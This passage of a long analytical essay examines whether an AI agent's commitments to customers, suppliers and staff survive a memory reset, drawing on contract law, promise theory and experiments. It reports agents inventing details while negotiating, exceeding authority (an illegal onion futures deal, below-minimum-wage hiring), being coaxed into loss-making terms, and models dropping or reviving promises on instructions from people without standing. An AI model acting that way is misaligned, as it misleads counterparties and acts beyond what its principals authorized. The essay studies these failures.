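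DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026. In civil cases alleging harm from an AI system, California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Katie Hass, Utah's head of consumer protection, has warned that "the chatbot did it" will not excuse deceptive practices, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*. Some businesses keep such promises without being ordered to. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honored prices that the company's software had wrongly quoted to customers.

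These sources offer only limited support for a general rule. They point fairly consistently toward holding a business to what its agent tells customers about the business's own goods, but they don't settle whether customers can demand the promised bargain or only compensation for relying on the promise.

### Obligations that nobody remembers

If the shop did owe something on 31 May, it is hard to see how the wipe could have ended it. Under the uniform act, a contract can form without any individual knowing its terms, and the shop can receive a message without knowing it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws treats an electronic record as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such records, in a form that system can process. It compares the unaware recipient to someone who never reads a notice sent by post. UNCITRAL does not require the person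 behind an automated system to be aware of its individual operations. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

An obligation that can begin without anyone knowing about it can presumably continue that way too. Suppose the roaster's confirmation arrived on 30 May and only the agent processed it. The shop then had a contract that no human there knew about. Two days later the agent had no record of it either, but the contract between the shop and the roaster had not changed.

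The wipe can change the evidence, and it will sometimes make a claim harder to prove if the other side kept no record. Moffatt, however, had a screenshot. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff without producing them, and lost that argument. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and didn't sufficiently explain why. The tribunal therefore inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. An operator that deleted its agent's conversations could likewise have no evidence to set against a customer's copy of the chat, and a tribunal might not accept the reset as a sufficient explanation.

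Not every promise is legally binding. The customer waiting for mugs gave the shop nothing in return for the promised email, and American contract law generally requires an exchange. Helms and colleagues note that, to avoid injustice, a court may still enforce a promise if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it and someone did. A customer who passed up the same mugs elsewhere might try that argument, though the loss is probably too small to sue over. The reset doesn't create a legal duty to send the email if the shop had none before.

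### People who kept their agents' bargains

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Each agent interviewed its owner for less than ten minutes and had a budget of $100. The agents then listed over 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without any human approval.

The agents' owners met and exchanged the goods themselves because the agents could not. One employee took home a snowboard identical to one he already had. Two others went through with a free day out with a dog, although the agents had invented details about a house move while negotiating it. The owners did all this after the agents had finished, and the agents did not need to remember the deals because the organizers had a record of each one.

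The organizers had promised participants beforehand that they would get to carry out the deals their agents made. They ran the market four times in parallel and told participants only at the end which run was real. Agents in the other three runs negotiated and reached deals in the same way, but no goods changed hands. The 186 deals in the real run therefore took effect because of a promise between people, made before any agent began negotiating. This supports the idea that such commitments belong to the people behind the agents. It is weak evidence about how strangers would behave over larger sums, since the participants were volunteers and colleagues, and the median item cost $12.

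Anthropic concludes that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That is too strong for contract formation, which American statutes have covered for about 25 years, but fair for many of the disputes that could follow.

In the second case, Andon Labs, a safety startup, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company card to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna hired the staff and wrote an attendance policy, then forgot it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lab eventually told Luna to search its memory for its rules. Luna found the policy and recommended firing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had also lost the staff schedule the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask if someone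 could come in.

The policy was still there for Luna to find, so the lapse was not a reset. The employment arrangement would have survived a reset, though. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so their wages never depended on what Luna could recall. The worker in the invented shop is in a similar position, since any claim to the Saturday shifts is against the owner.

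Andon Market's customers depended on Luna as well. When two doctors tried to buy something there in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorized the human employee to take payment. The doctors spent about two weeks sorting out the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken. After a reset, a business that leaves all its dealings to an agent may still owe its customers everything the agent promised and have nobody on hand who can deliver it.

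### When it is unclear who stands behind the agent

Many shops will rent an agent from a software company instead of running their own, so when the agent orders coffee, it may be unclear whether the shop or the platform is the buyer. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, that would depend first on what the parties agreed, which can include platform rules that both have accepted. Without such an agreement, the buyer would be the person with the strongest link to the order, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is usual in the trade. Nearly all of these factors point to the shop. The shop may have a separate claim against the platform, which the Model Law leaves to the contract between them. This suggests that if the platform wiped the agent's memory during an upgrade, the shop would still owe the roaster and would have to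 take up its losses with the platform.

The Hangzhou chatbot is a harder case. Its provider deployed and controlled it but did not use it for the purpose of offering anyone money, and the Model Law's wording could be read either way. Businesses can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on terms in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of May 2026.

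The cup price raises a different problem, because two agents negotiated it and perhaps no human on either side has read it. Section 14 expressly covers that situation, and the Act's drafters had a similar one in mind in 1999, in which a carmaker's computer sends orders to a supplier's. Apparent authority is harder to apply, since it depends on what the other side reasonably believed, and the other side was a program. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a related question, how to establish what a party intended or knew when software acted for it. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which the party began using it. The drafters left the matter to judges.

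After 1 June, the supplier's agent has the only working record of the cup price. If the supplier reset its agent in the same week, both firms could be legally bound for months to a price that neither could look up. The contract would have no practical effect until someone found an old message.

The argument is weakest when nobody can find an operator. Rajagopalan, in the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, writes that an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in the responsible role, and concludes that enforcement matters more than legal status. Suppose the roaster had been selling to an agent that someone set up under a false name and then abandoned. That person may still owe for the coffee, but the roaster doesn't know whom to bill. In practice, it can collect only from the agent and any payment account the agent controls. A reset could therefore leave the roaster unpaid, even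 though it wouldn't cancel the debt.

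## Who can release an agent's promise

A commitment that outlasts the agent's memory can still end if someone entitled to give it up does so. This act is called release, and being entitled to release a particular commitment is called standing. For example, the customer waiting for mugs may find the same ones elsewhere and tell the shop not to bother with the email. That message ends the commitment because the customer has standing. The same message from the customer's neighbor would not end it, because the neighbor has no standing.

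### The counterparty's power

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that people want both reliable information about what others will do and authority over some of it, and that a promise transfers this authority. Someone who promises a colleague a lift home gives the colleague the right to decide whether the lift must happen. The colleague can insist on it, for a good reason or a bad one, or release the driver from the promise. A driver who kept the right to change plans and send a warning instead would not have transferred any authority to the colleague.

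In Owens's account, people who only predict what they will do, rather than promise it, must be sincere, have reasonable grounds and warn others if the prediction is going to fail. A shop's agent makes both predictions and promises. If it tells a customer that the mugs should arrive by Friday and the delivery slips, a warning is enough. If it says "I'll email you when they arrive", warning the customer later that no email is coming doesn't release it from the promise, because only the customer can do that.

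In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) gives the promisee the power to release the promisor, insist on performance, claim an apology after a breach, and forgive. Third parties may rightly blame someone for breaking a promise, but they can't do any of these things on the promisee's behalf. *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* places release before performance and forgiveness after a violation. If the worker loses a Saturday in June because of the reset, the worker can forgive the shop for that shift but can no longer release the shop from its promise for that day.

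One can accept all this without accepting Owens's theory. Taylor (2013), reviewing Owens's later book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, suggests that ordinary social practices could explain much of how obligations are structured. T. M. Scanlon, whom Owens argues against, bases promises on the expectations people deliberately create in others, but Scanlon's principle also requires the promisor to perform unless the other person consents or some special justification applies.

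### Release and cancellation in Singh's theory

Computer scientists took up the same idea when they began designing systems of many interacting programs. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as

C(x, y, G, p)

where the debtor x is committed to the creditor y to bring about p, in the context of a group G. The group is what this version adds to the four-part definition from earlier. It contains both parties, its norms apply to what they do, and it acts as a court of appeal when they disagree.

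Singh lists six operations on a commitment: creating it, discharging it by bringing about what was promised, delegating it to a new debtor, assigning it to a new creditor, cancelling it, and releasing the debtor from it. The debtor can cancel a commitment within limits set by the group's policies. The creditor or the group can release the debtor, which counts as neither success nor failure.

Commitments range from those the debtor can never cancel to those the debtor can cancel at will. Singh finds the cases in between more interesting, such as a rule that the debtor may cancel one commitment only after cancelling another. Cancelling can also leave the debtor at fault. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* reproduces a life cycle in which a release leads to the state "terminated", while a cancellation can lead to either "terminated" or "violated". Singh (2019)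 notes in the teaching slides *Service-Oriented Computing* that a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it.

The most useful part of Singh's theory for resets is the claim that commitments exist in the world, not in anybody's mind. Singh gives the example of mailing a student an offer of a research assistantship. The commitment exists once the letter is mailed, before the student knows of it. If the letter goes missing, Singh may escape the commitment, but only because the student and the group are unaware of it. Anyone who produced the letter could prove that the commitment held. A reset reverses the positions, because the shop has lost its copy and the counterparty may still have the letter.

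### A definition of standing

Wei and colleagues build on Singh's account to define the set of people who can release a commitment c:

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

The set of people who can release a commitment contains the counterparty y, anyone the counterparty has named to decide about it, and anyone the operator's policy π empowers to release it. Standing depends on both the person and the commitment, so a colleague may have it for one promise but not another. Seniority doesn't confer standing. If the worker's manager tells the agent to forget about Saturdays, the worker still has a claim, unless the worker had left the decision to the manager or a policy gave the manager that power. Whether the shop can lawfully change the shifts anyway is a separate question.

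People without standing can't release an agent's promise, but they can still supply evidence. If a coworker says that the worker no longer wants Saturdays, the agent should ask the worker, and if the coworker says that the shop will be closed on Saturdays, the agent should check whether that is true.

In this definition, the operator's policy has the role that Singh gave to the group. This works in a company chat, where everyone has the same employer. It fits the shop less well, because the roaster and the customers don't belong to anything the owner runs. A group that includes both the shop and the roaster might be an online marketplace with its own rules, or the legal system. The owner's policy can determine which of the shop's staff may give up the shop's claims, but it is hard to see how it could determine who may give up the roaster's.

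### Why a reset releases nothing

A promise is released only when someone with standing to release it acts to give up the claim. The owner, who wiped the agent's notes on 1 June, is on the debtor's side of all six commitments and so lacked standing to release them. The wipe also didn't express any decision by the roaster, the customers or the worker, who took no part in it and probably didn't know about it. None of these writers discusses resets, but it follows from their accounts, with little added, that the wipe released none of the commitments.

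The reset is not quite a cancellation in Singh's sense either, because cancelling means revoking a particular commitment, and the owner may not have known that the agent had made any. If a promised email is then never sent, the shop has failed to do what it owed.

The counterparty's silence shouldn't count as a release. Owens allows that silence usually counts as accepting a promise, since most people want what the promise offers. By the same reasoning, silence is poor evidence that someone has given up what they were promised. A roaster who hears about the reset and says nothing most likely expects the shop to keep paying.

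Promises to the owner are a partial exception. If an agent has agreed to send its owner a sales summary every Monday, the owner is the counterparty and can release the agent at any time. But an owner who resets the agent because it is sluggish has not decided to do without the summary, and may be annoyed when it doesn't arrive.

### When the operator reserves a power to cancel

The last part of Wei and colleagues' definition seems to let operators avoid all this. If the shop had a policy that read "The owner may cancel anything the agent agrees to, and resetting the agent cancels everything," then, taken literally, the policy would give the owner standing over all six commitments, and the reset would release them.

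Owens would say that an agent under such a policy isn't making promises, because a promisor who can back out at will has given the other side no authority. People can state an intention without promising, but they do so openly, with words such as "but I'm not promising". A reservation the customer never hears can't turn a promise into a mere statement of intention.

Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, makes a better case for the operator, arguing that either side can end some real obligations. Members of a political party owe it loyalty while they belong, and others can fairly blame them for plotting with its opponents, yet they can end the obligation by resigning. (Molina reserves the word "commitment" for obligations of this kind, which is narrower than its use here.) A reader who agrees with Thomas Hobbes that obligation begins where liberty ends may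 deny that a duty one can end at will is a duty. Molina replies that by this point the dispute may be only about words.

A party can leave a two-key obligation only if the other side accepted the arrangement on those terms at the start and the party leaving tells them. A secret policy doesn't release the agent, because the other side never accepted it. Wiping the agent without telling the other side also leaves the obligation in place, even if the owner had validly reserved a power to cancel.

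Requiring the counterparty to have known about the policy is probably too strict, because employees accept company rules, and customers accept terms of sale, that they have never read. A more plausible requirement is that the counterparty had a fair chance to find out about the policy before relying on the promise. A customer has no such chance if the policy appears only in the agent's private instructions. The doctrine of apparent authority supports the same conclusion.

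A more careful owner could get the roaster to agree in advance that the coffee order lapses whenever the agent is reset. The order would then end on its own terms, without a release. But the roaster can't see resets. Chopra and Singh (2009) point out in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* that parties who observe different events have trouble staying in agreement about their commitments. Unless the shop told it about a reset, the roaster would keep delivering coffee under an order that no longer existed.

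### Testing whose word agents obey

Wei and colleagues tested whether language models can tell who has standing to release an assistant from a promise. They scripted company chats in which a team shares one assistant. In each, a team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering monitor arms when a quote comes in. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise so that it was the same in every version. Unrelated messages follow, then someone tries to cancel the request, and later an automated message announces that the condition holds.

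The conversations covered fifteen situations, or "cells".

| Who speaks, and how | Cells | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | 1 | Keep the promise |
| The requester, directly or by a hint | 2 | Drop it |
| A delegate the requester named, directly or by a hint | 2 | Drop it and tell the requester |
| The requester's manager, directly or by a hint | 2 | Keep the promise |
| A peer, directly or by a hint | 2 | Keep the promise |
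| A bot, directly | 1 | Keep the promise |
| A manager or a peer, reporting that the requester cancelled | 2 | Ask the requester |
| A peer, claiming truly or falsely that the action is impossible | 2 | Check the claim |
| A peer, saying "go ahead after all" once the requester has cancelled | 1 | Leave it dropped |

The researchers crossed these cells with eight kinds of task, three wordings, a short or long wait, and the presence or absence of a policy, for a total of 1,440 episodes. They used two kinds of task for tuning and reported results on the 1,080 episodes from the other six. The policy, one paragraph in the assistant's instructions, allowed only the requester or a named delegate to cancel, gave managers no automatic power to do so, and required the assistant to check with the requester if anyone else tried. It therefore gave no one new authority to cancel, and the experiment doesn't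 show how models treat an operator who has reserved that power.

An agent can make two opposite errors. It can drop a promise on the word of someone without standing to release it, which the paper calls unauthorized release, or carry out a promise that someone with standing has already released, which it calls override. A test has to measure both, because an agent can avoid unauthorized release by never dropping a promise and avoid override by dropping every promise. The table gives the percentage of runs with each error, without the policy and then with it.

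| Model | Performed a released promise | Dropped a promise without standing or checking | Obeyed a peer's "go ahead after all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 94 → 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 100 → 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 67 → 44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 72 → 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 72 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 8 → 0 |

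Llama's figure in the middle column mostly reflects forgetting, since it dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them. The figures without the policy leave out direct cancellations and hints from managers, because without a rule there is no single right answer about whether a manager can cancel a promise.

Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, typically acknowledged a cancellation and then lost track of it. In one episode it answered, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda was final. It still acted in 69% of runs after the requester directly canceled.

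Larger models rarely did this, but they usually accepted a cancellation no matter who sent it. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise after a peer's direct cancellation in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%, mostly without asking anyone. GPT-6.1 Sol was more cautious when a message left room for doubt, but its caution depended on the sender's rank. It checked with the requester in 89% of runs when a peer reported that the requester had cancelled, and in none when the manager reported it.

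Nearly all the models obeyed when a peer, not the requester, revived a cancelled request. Many acted without waiting for the original condition to be met, and in 83% of its runs, Qwen3.5-9B acted as soon as the peer spoke. A peer who can't cancel the agent's promise to the requester can't restore it either, so an agent should be as suspicious of a peer's "go ahead after all" as of "don't bother".

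### Supplying the rule, the owner or the status

To find out what the models were missing, the researchers replaced the policy with different kinds of correct information. A single sentence, stating that a promise belongs to the person who received it, cut unauthorized release from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It made little difference to Gemma or GPT-6 Luna, and it didn't fix override in the small models.

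The next setup added a note at every step that named the open commitment and the person it was for. Unauthorized release fell further, to 10% for Qwen3.8-27B and to zero for GPT-6.1 Sol. But override rose from 53% to 74% for Gemma and from 21% to 37% for GPT-6 Luna, because the note still listed the commitment as open after the requester had cancelled it, and the models acted on the note.

Adding a status line reduced override to 32% for Gemma, 24% for Qwen3.5-9B and 3% for GPT-6 Luna, but didn't help Llama. The line changed to "released by" and a name when someone with the authority to cancel the promise did so. So unauthorized release came mostly from lacking information about who could release the promise, and override from failing to track whether the promise was still in force.

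Letting a model reason before answering had a similar effect to using a larger model. Gemma's override rate without the policy fell from 53% to 9%, but its unauthorized releases became more common. Newer and stronger models may therefore keep better track of cancellations but still need an explicit rule about who can make them.

### A ledger the agent keeps itself

A working agent has no researcher to supply the correct status, so Wei and colleagues had the models keep their own commitment ledgers. A commitment ledger is a record, separate from the agent's working memory, of what is owed, to whom, and whether it is still owed. In the experiment, each entry listed the person, the promise and its status (open, released, done or on hold). The model could also note who had caused a change. The software showed the model its ledger after every message. The researchers told the model to record every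 promise and every change, but not who was allowed to release a promise.

The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no override to fix. All figures are percentages of runs. A false release is an entry that marks a promise as released because someone without standing to release it said so. Strict accuracy is the share of runs with the right response, which includes telling the requester when a delegate cancels or when a true claim makes the action impossible.

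| Model | Performed a released promise: no ledger → ledger | False releases: ledger → ledger and policy | Strict accuracy: policy → ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 6 | 67 → 46 | 44 → 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 4 | 84 → 14 | 59 → 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 24 | 85 → 68 | 35 → 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 49 → 83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 0 | 77 → 1 | 63 → 73 |

With a ledger, four of the five models almost stopped carrying out promises they had been released from. The fifth, Llama, also recorded the releases but often ignored them. Without a policy, however, the models also recorded releases from people who had no right to grant them, in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those records. Corrected for ordinary forgetting, Gemma's rate of unauthorized release rose from 11% to 55%.

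The ledger and policy together beat the policy alone for every model, but the gain was clear only for GPT-6 Luna because the other models' margins of error overlapped. The setting was also artificial. The conversations were scripted and in English, only the requester replied to questions, and every action was a small office task.

### Inheriting a ledger after a reset

Wei and colleagues never reset an agent between making a promise and having to keep it. Their models had access to the conversation as well as the ledger, while a reset agent might have only the ledger. Applying their results to resets is therefore inference, but they give some idea of what an inherited ledger should contain.

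A list of promises and counterparties isn't enough to stop an agent from carrying out promises it has been released from. Gemma and GPT-6 Luna carried out more of these promises when they had such a list than when they didn't, even though the cancellation was in the same conversation. An agent whose memory had been reset wouldn't have that conversation, so it would have even less reason to doubt an entry that still looked open.

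A wrong release could do more harm after a reset than before it. Suppose the old agent marked the Saturday shifts "released" because the manager said to forget them. If the entry is only that word, the new agent will probably drop the shifts, and nothing in its records will suggest a mistake. If the entry is "released by the manager", an agent with a policy on releases can see that the worker never agreed, and ask.

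Delegations belong in the ledger for the same reason. If the customer with the $4,000 order told the old agent in May that a business partner would decide about it, the partner can release the agent from its promise. A fresh agent without that note would treat the partner's cancellation as a stranger's and write to the customer to check. That would be a nuisance, but less harmful than dropping a promise that still stands.

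Completed releases are also worth keeping in the ledger. Suppose, as before, that the freelancer agreed in May to end the retainer. A ledger that lists only live commitments would have no entry for it, so an agent with no memory of the release would probably obey an instruction to keep up the payments. An entry reading "retainer, released by the freelancer, 20 May" would give the agent a reason to question the instruction and stop the transfer.

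## When an operator must honor, may renegotiate or may retract

If nobody with standing has released the shop from a commitment, the owner can honor it, renegotiate it by getting the counterparty to accept new terms, or retract it. Retracting means withdrawing without the counterparty's consent, whether or not the law allows that. The owner can't just declare the commitment released, because release requires standing under Wei and colleagues' definition. No rule on automated contracts lists a memory reset as a ground for withdrawing, so applying the general law and philosophy of promises to a reset is an inference.

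### The case for honoring everything

One policy is to keep every commitment the agent made. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the cost of a chatbot's errors should fall on the party best placed to prevent them. A business chooses to use the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, but a customer cannot check whether anyone authorized a promise. If a disclaimer could cancel such promises, businesses could save money on staff and leave their customers to pay for the software's mistakes. We can infer that the argument is stronger after a reset, because the owner also chose when to wipe the agent and whether to save its records first, and the roaster had no say in either.

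The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how a commentator named Oliver would build this into contract law. Under Oliver's proposal, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an "open offer" to deal on whatever terms the program gives. Courts would then not have to work out what the software believed or intended, which the ordinary rules on mistake and bad faith might otherwise require. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) reaches a similar result for buyers under English law. A merchant can't tell whether a customer is using AI, while the customer decides what to use it for, so the customer should bear the risk of the terms the AI accepts. On that reasoning, the roaster's terms apply even if no human at the shop has read them.

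"Whatever terms" is too broad. An owner who lets an agent answer customers has not obviously offered to sell at any price, and few customers would think they had. Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quotes, doubts that vague instructions to an algorithm show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Honoring every commitment would also reward people for pressing an agent until it agrees to bad terms. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a small shop in the company's office, and mischievous employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

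### What a reasonable counterparty would have believed

A narrower policy is for the shop to keep only the promises that a reasonable person in the counterparty's place would have believed it meant. Apparent authority already works this way, as does the optional article on unexpected outputs in UNCITRAL's model law. The policy protects people who trusted the shop, but not those who knew it didn't mean the promise. Two disputes show how much the results can vary.

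The British shop whose chatbot issued a code for 80% off, mentioned earlier, cancelled the order, which was worth thousands of pounds, and refunded the deposit. According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the customer had spent an hour persuading the chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. This account comes from a single Reddit post, so the evidence is thin. If the account is right, the hour of persuasion weakens the customer's claim, because the customer had good reason to suspect that the shop had never chosen that price. Someone who asked once about discounts and got the same code would have a stronger claim. On this test, refunding the deposit without compensating the customer for the lost discount seems about right.

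The other dispute began when Robert Brown's air conditioner failed in Utah. KSL reports that Brown had a contract with Choice Home Warranty. As he described it, the firm could repair the unit, replace it or pay the cost of a replacement. Brown turned down an offer that would have left him $1,800 out of pocket and used the firm's chat window to ask for the maximum payout of $3,000 instead. The chat agent agreed and later told him that payment was under way. When no money came, he phoned and learned that the agent was an AI system that had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating to people". The firm refused to pay. After a KSL reporter contacted it, the firm told Brown it would honor the offer, and he received a check.

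That outcome sets no precedent, since no court ruled and Utah's consumer protection division didn't investigate. Brown's claim was still much stronger than the discount customer's. He already had a contract that allowed for a payout, and he asked openly for a sum he took to be its maximum. He received confirmation of that sum more than once through the firm's own channel, and a reasonable customer would have believed it.

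Gilbert + Tobin points out that reasonableness is an uncertain standard, and more so with AI, which people should expect to behave unpredictably. The standard would also let a careless operator honor fewer promises, because the more often a shop's agent misquotes prices or forgets its promises, the less reasonable it becomes to believe the agent.

### Withdrawing and paying compensation

An owner could instead treat the reset as a natural point to withdraw from deals that no human chose, and pay for any harm. The strongest argument for this is that most counterparties in trade care about not losing money. If the owner promptly tells the customer in writing and covers what they lost by trusting the agent, the customer is no worse off than if the agent had never made the promise. The owner also avoids deals that would cost them more than the customer would gain.

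Whether that is enough depends on why promises bind people. *The value of a promise* (1992) describes two traditional answers. Under expectation theories, it is wrong to disappoint an expectation one has created, while reliance theories focus on what people did because of the promise. Reliance theories suit the owner best, because if the discount customer has not yet acted on the promise, a prompt message leaves no loss to compensate. Some philosophers think a promisor need only warn the other person before that person acts on the promise, but most think promises require more.

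T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise can wrong someone who hasn't relied on it. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, retells his example of a person with an embarrassing secret who asks someone else to promise not to reveal it. The person would have done nothing differently without the promise, but revealing the secret would still wrong them. Scanlon concludes that the assurance a promise provides has value in itself. On this view, the customer waiting for mugs has a claim to the email even if no other shop had them, and the owner can't buy out that claim by covering losses, because there are none.

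Assurance theories have difficulty explaining why unreliable promisors must keep their promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes Scanlon's case of the profligate pal, who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If the duty comes from the expectation, he seems to have no duty. By the same reasoning, a shop with a notoriously forgetful agent would not have to keep its promises, which can't be right. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) raises the related objection that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises, and defends a modified version that avoids this problem.

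Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's theory is circular. The customer trusts the shop because the shop has a duty to do what it promised, but that duty is supposed to arise from the customer's trust. A business can escape this circle more easily than a friend can, because its customers can trust it partly on the grounds that it has a reputation to protect and they can sue. But this answer relies on social institutions, and Scanlon wanted to explain promises without them.

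Contract law gives the owner less room than the reliance theorists would. Common-law courts usually order a business that breaks a contract to pay money rather than perform. They normally award expectation damages, which put the other side in the financial position it would have been in if the business had performed. Reliance damages cover only what the other side lost by trusting the promise, and restitution returns what it handed over. If the customer had accepted the 80% discount, expectation damages would be $3,200, reliance damages might be nothing, and restitution would return any deposit. Under German law, the customer can generally demand the goods themselves. In most common-law countries, the owner can therefore withdraw and pay compensation, but this is still a breach and usually expensive.

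### Exits that are not breaches

The shop may be able to get out of the commitment without breaching it. Ordinary contract law provides several ways to do this, and none depends on what the agent remembers.

| Way out | What it takes | Where the rules differ |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking an offer | The withdrawal reaches the other side before it accepts | American sales law holds a merchant to a signed promise to keep an offer open, for up to three months. In German law, most offers bind until the time for a normal reply has passed. |
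| Using a cancellation right | A contract term or a statute | EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. The seller gets no such right. |
| Ending a contract with no end date | Reasonable notice, or the period in the contract | French law also makes a business liable for abruptly ending an established commercial relationship. |
| Agreeing on a change | The counterparty's consent | American sales law enforces a good-faith change even if one side gives nothing for it. English law generally wants something in return. |

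The reset can't count as revocation or notice, because both require a message to the other side and none was sent. An owner who renegotiates should also avoid telling the roaster that the reset has already cancelled the order. That statement is false, and a counterparty who agrees to new terms relying on a false statement can often undo the agreement.

Illegality is also grounds for retracting a commitment, and it stopped one deal at Anthropic's office shop. An engineer asked the shop's agents for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed immediately. Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the contract price and the market price. Neither Cash nor the shopkeeping agent saw a problem.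 Cash called the deal off after another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans this kind of contract.

Nobody had finalized the deal, so the shop could have withdrawn for any reason. If the contract had been final, the shop would have had a duty not to carry it out, and the engineer could hardly have demanded that it do so. A reset is dangerous here because the agent might lose the warning but keep the plan. To a new agent, a note reading "onions, January, $0.65" would look like an ordinary purchase.

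An illegal term doesn't always free the operator from its obligations. In the same experiment, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire. If the employee had worked a shift, the shop would still have owed at least the minimum wage.

### Mistakes the other side knew about

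The leading case on mistakes in automated deals is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with an algorithm that offered to sell ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each when there were few or no other orders. In April 2017, after Quoine failed to update several critical systems, the exchange automatically closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available. That price was B2C2's, which Gilbert + Tobin puts at 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and a four-judge majority held it liable for doing so, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

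Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. Singapore law has two versions of this defense. At common law, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, the court can set the contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted doubts in English authorities about whether the equitable version exists in England.

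The defense failed partly because the court treated the customers' assumption that the exchange would work properly as a mistake about the circumstances of the deal, not its terms. It relied on an 1871 case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. Unless their age was part of the bargain, the trainer had to take them, even if the seller knew what the trainer believed.

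The court also had to decide whose knowledge mattered, since no human knew about the trades when they happened. It asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the formation of the contracts, the programmer of B2C2's algorithm knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that the programmer had no such motive and that one purpose of the fallback price was to keep the trading software supplied with prices. The appeal court saw no reason to disagree. *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked whether the error was obvious to a reasonable person.

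 By that test, as *Algorithmic Contracts* describes it, a court could set a contract aside without searching any programmer's mind.

For a shop, the difference matters most when two agents made the deal. Suppose cups normally cost 20 cents and the supplier's agent agreed to 2 cents. The majority would ask whether someone had set up the shop's agent to exploit such slips, while Mance would ask whether a sensible buyer would have noticed. The majority's question is a poor fit for language models. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Nobody programs a language model to agree to a particular price, so there will often be no programmer's intention to find.

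The ruling offers little help to an owner who wants to escape the 80% discount by saying that the agent malfunctioned, because that sounds like the traders' mistaken assumption that the exchange would work. The owner would have a better chance by showing that the customer knew the shop didn't mean to charge that price, and an hour of coaxing would be some evidence of that. American courts may be more forgiving. They can undo a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, unless the mistaken side bore the risk. Under either approach, the owner can't claim mistake just because a later reset made the agent forget the deal, though the reset may destroy the logs that would have proved a mistake.

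### Ratifying a deal that nobody remembers

If the agent exceeded its authority, the shop may still have to keep the deal because of what the owner did afterwards. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, defines ratification as affirming someone else's earlier act, which gives it the same effect as an authorized one. According to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, a business can ratify an act by accepting its benefits or not challenging it, though American courts have not yet decided how this applies to AI agents.

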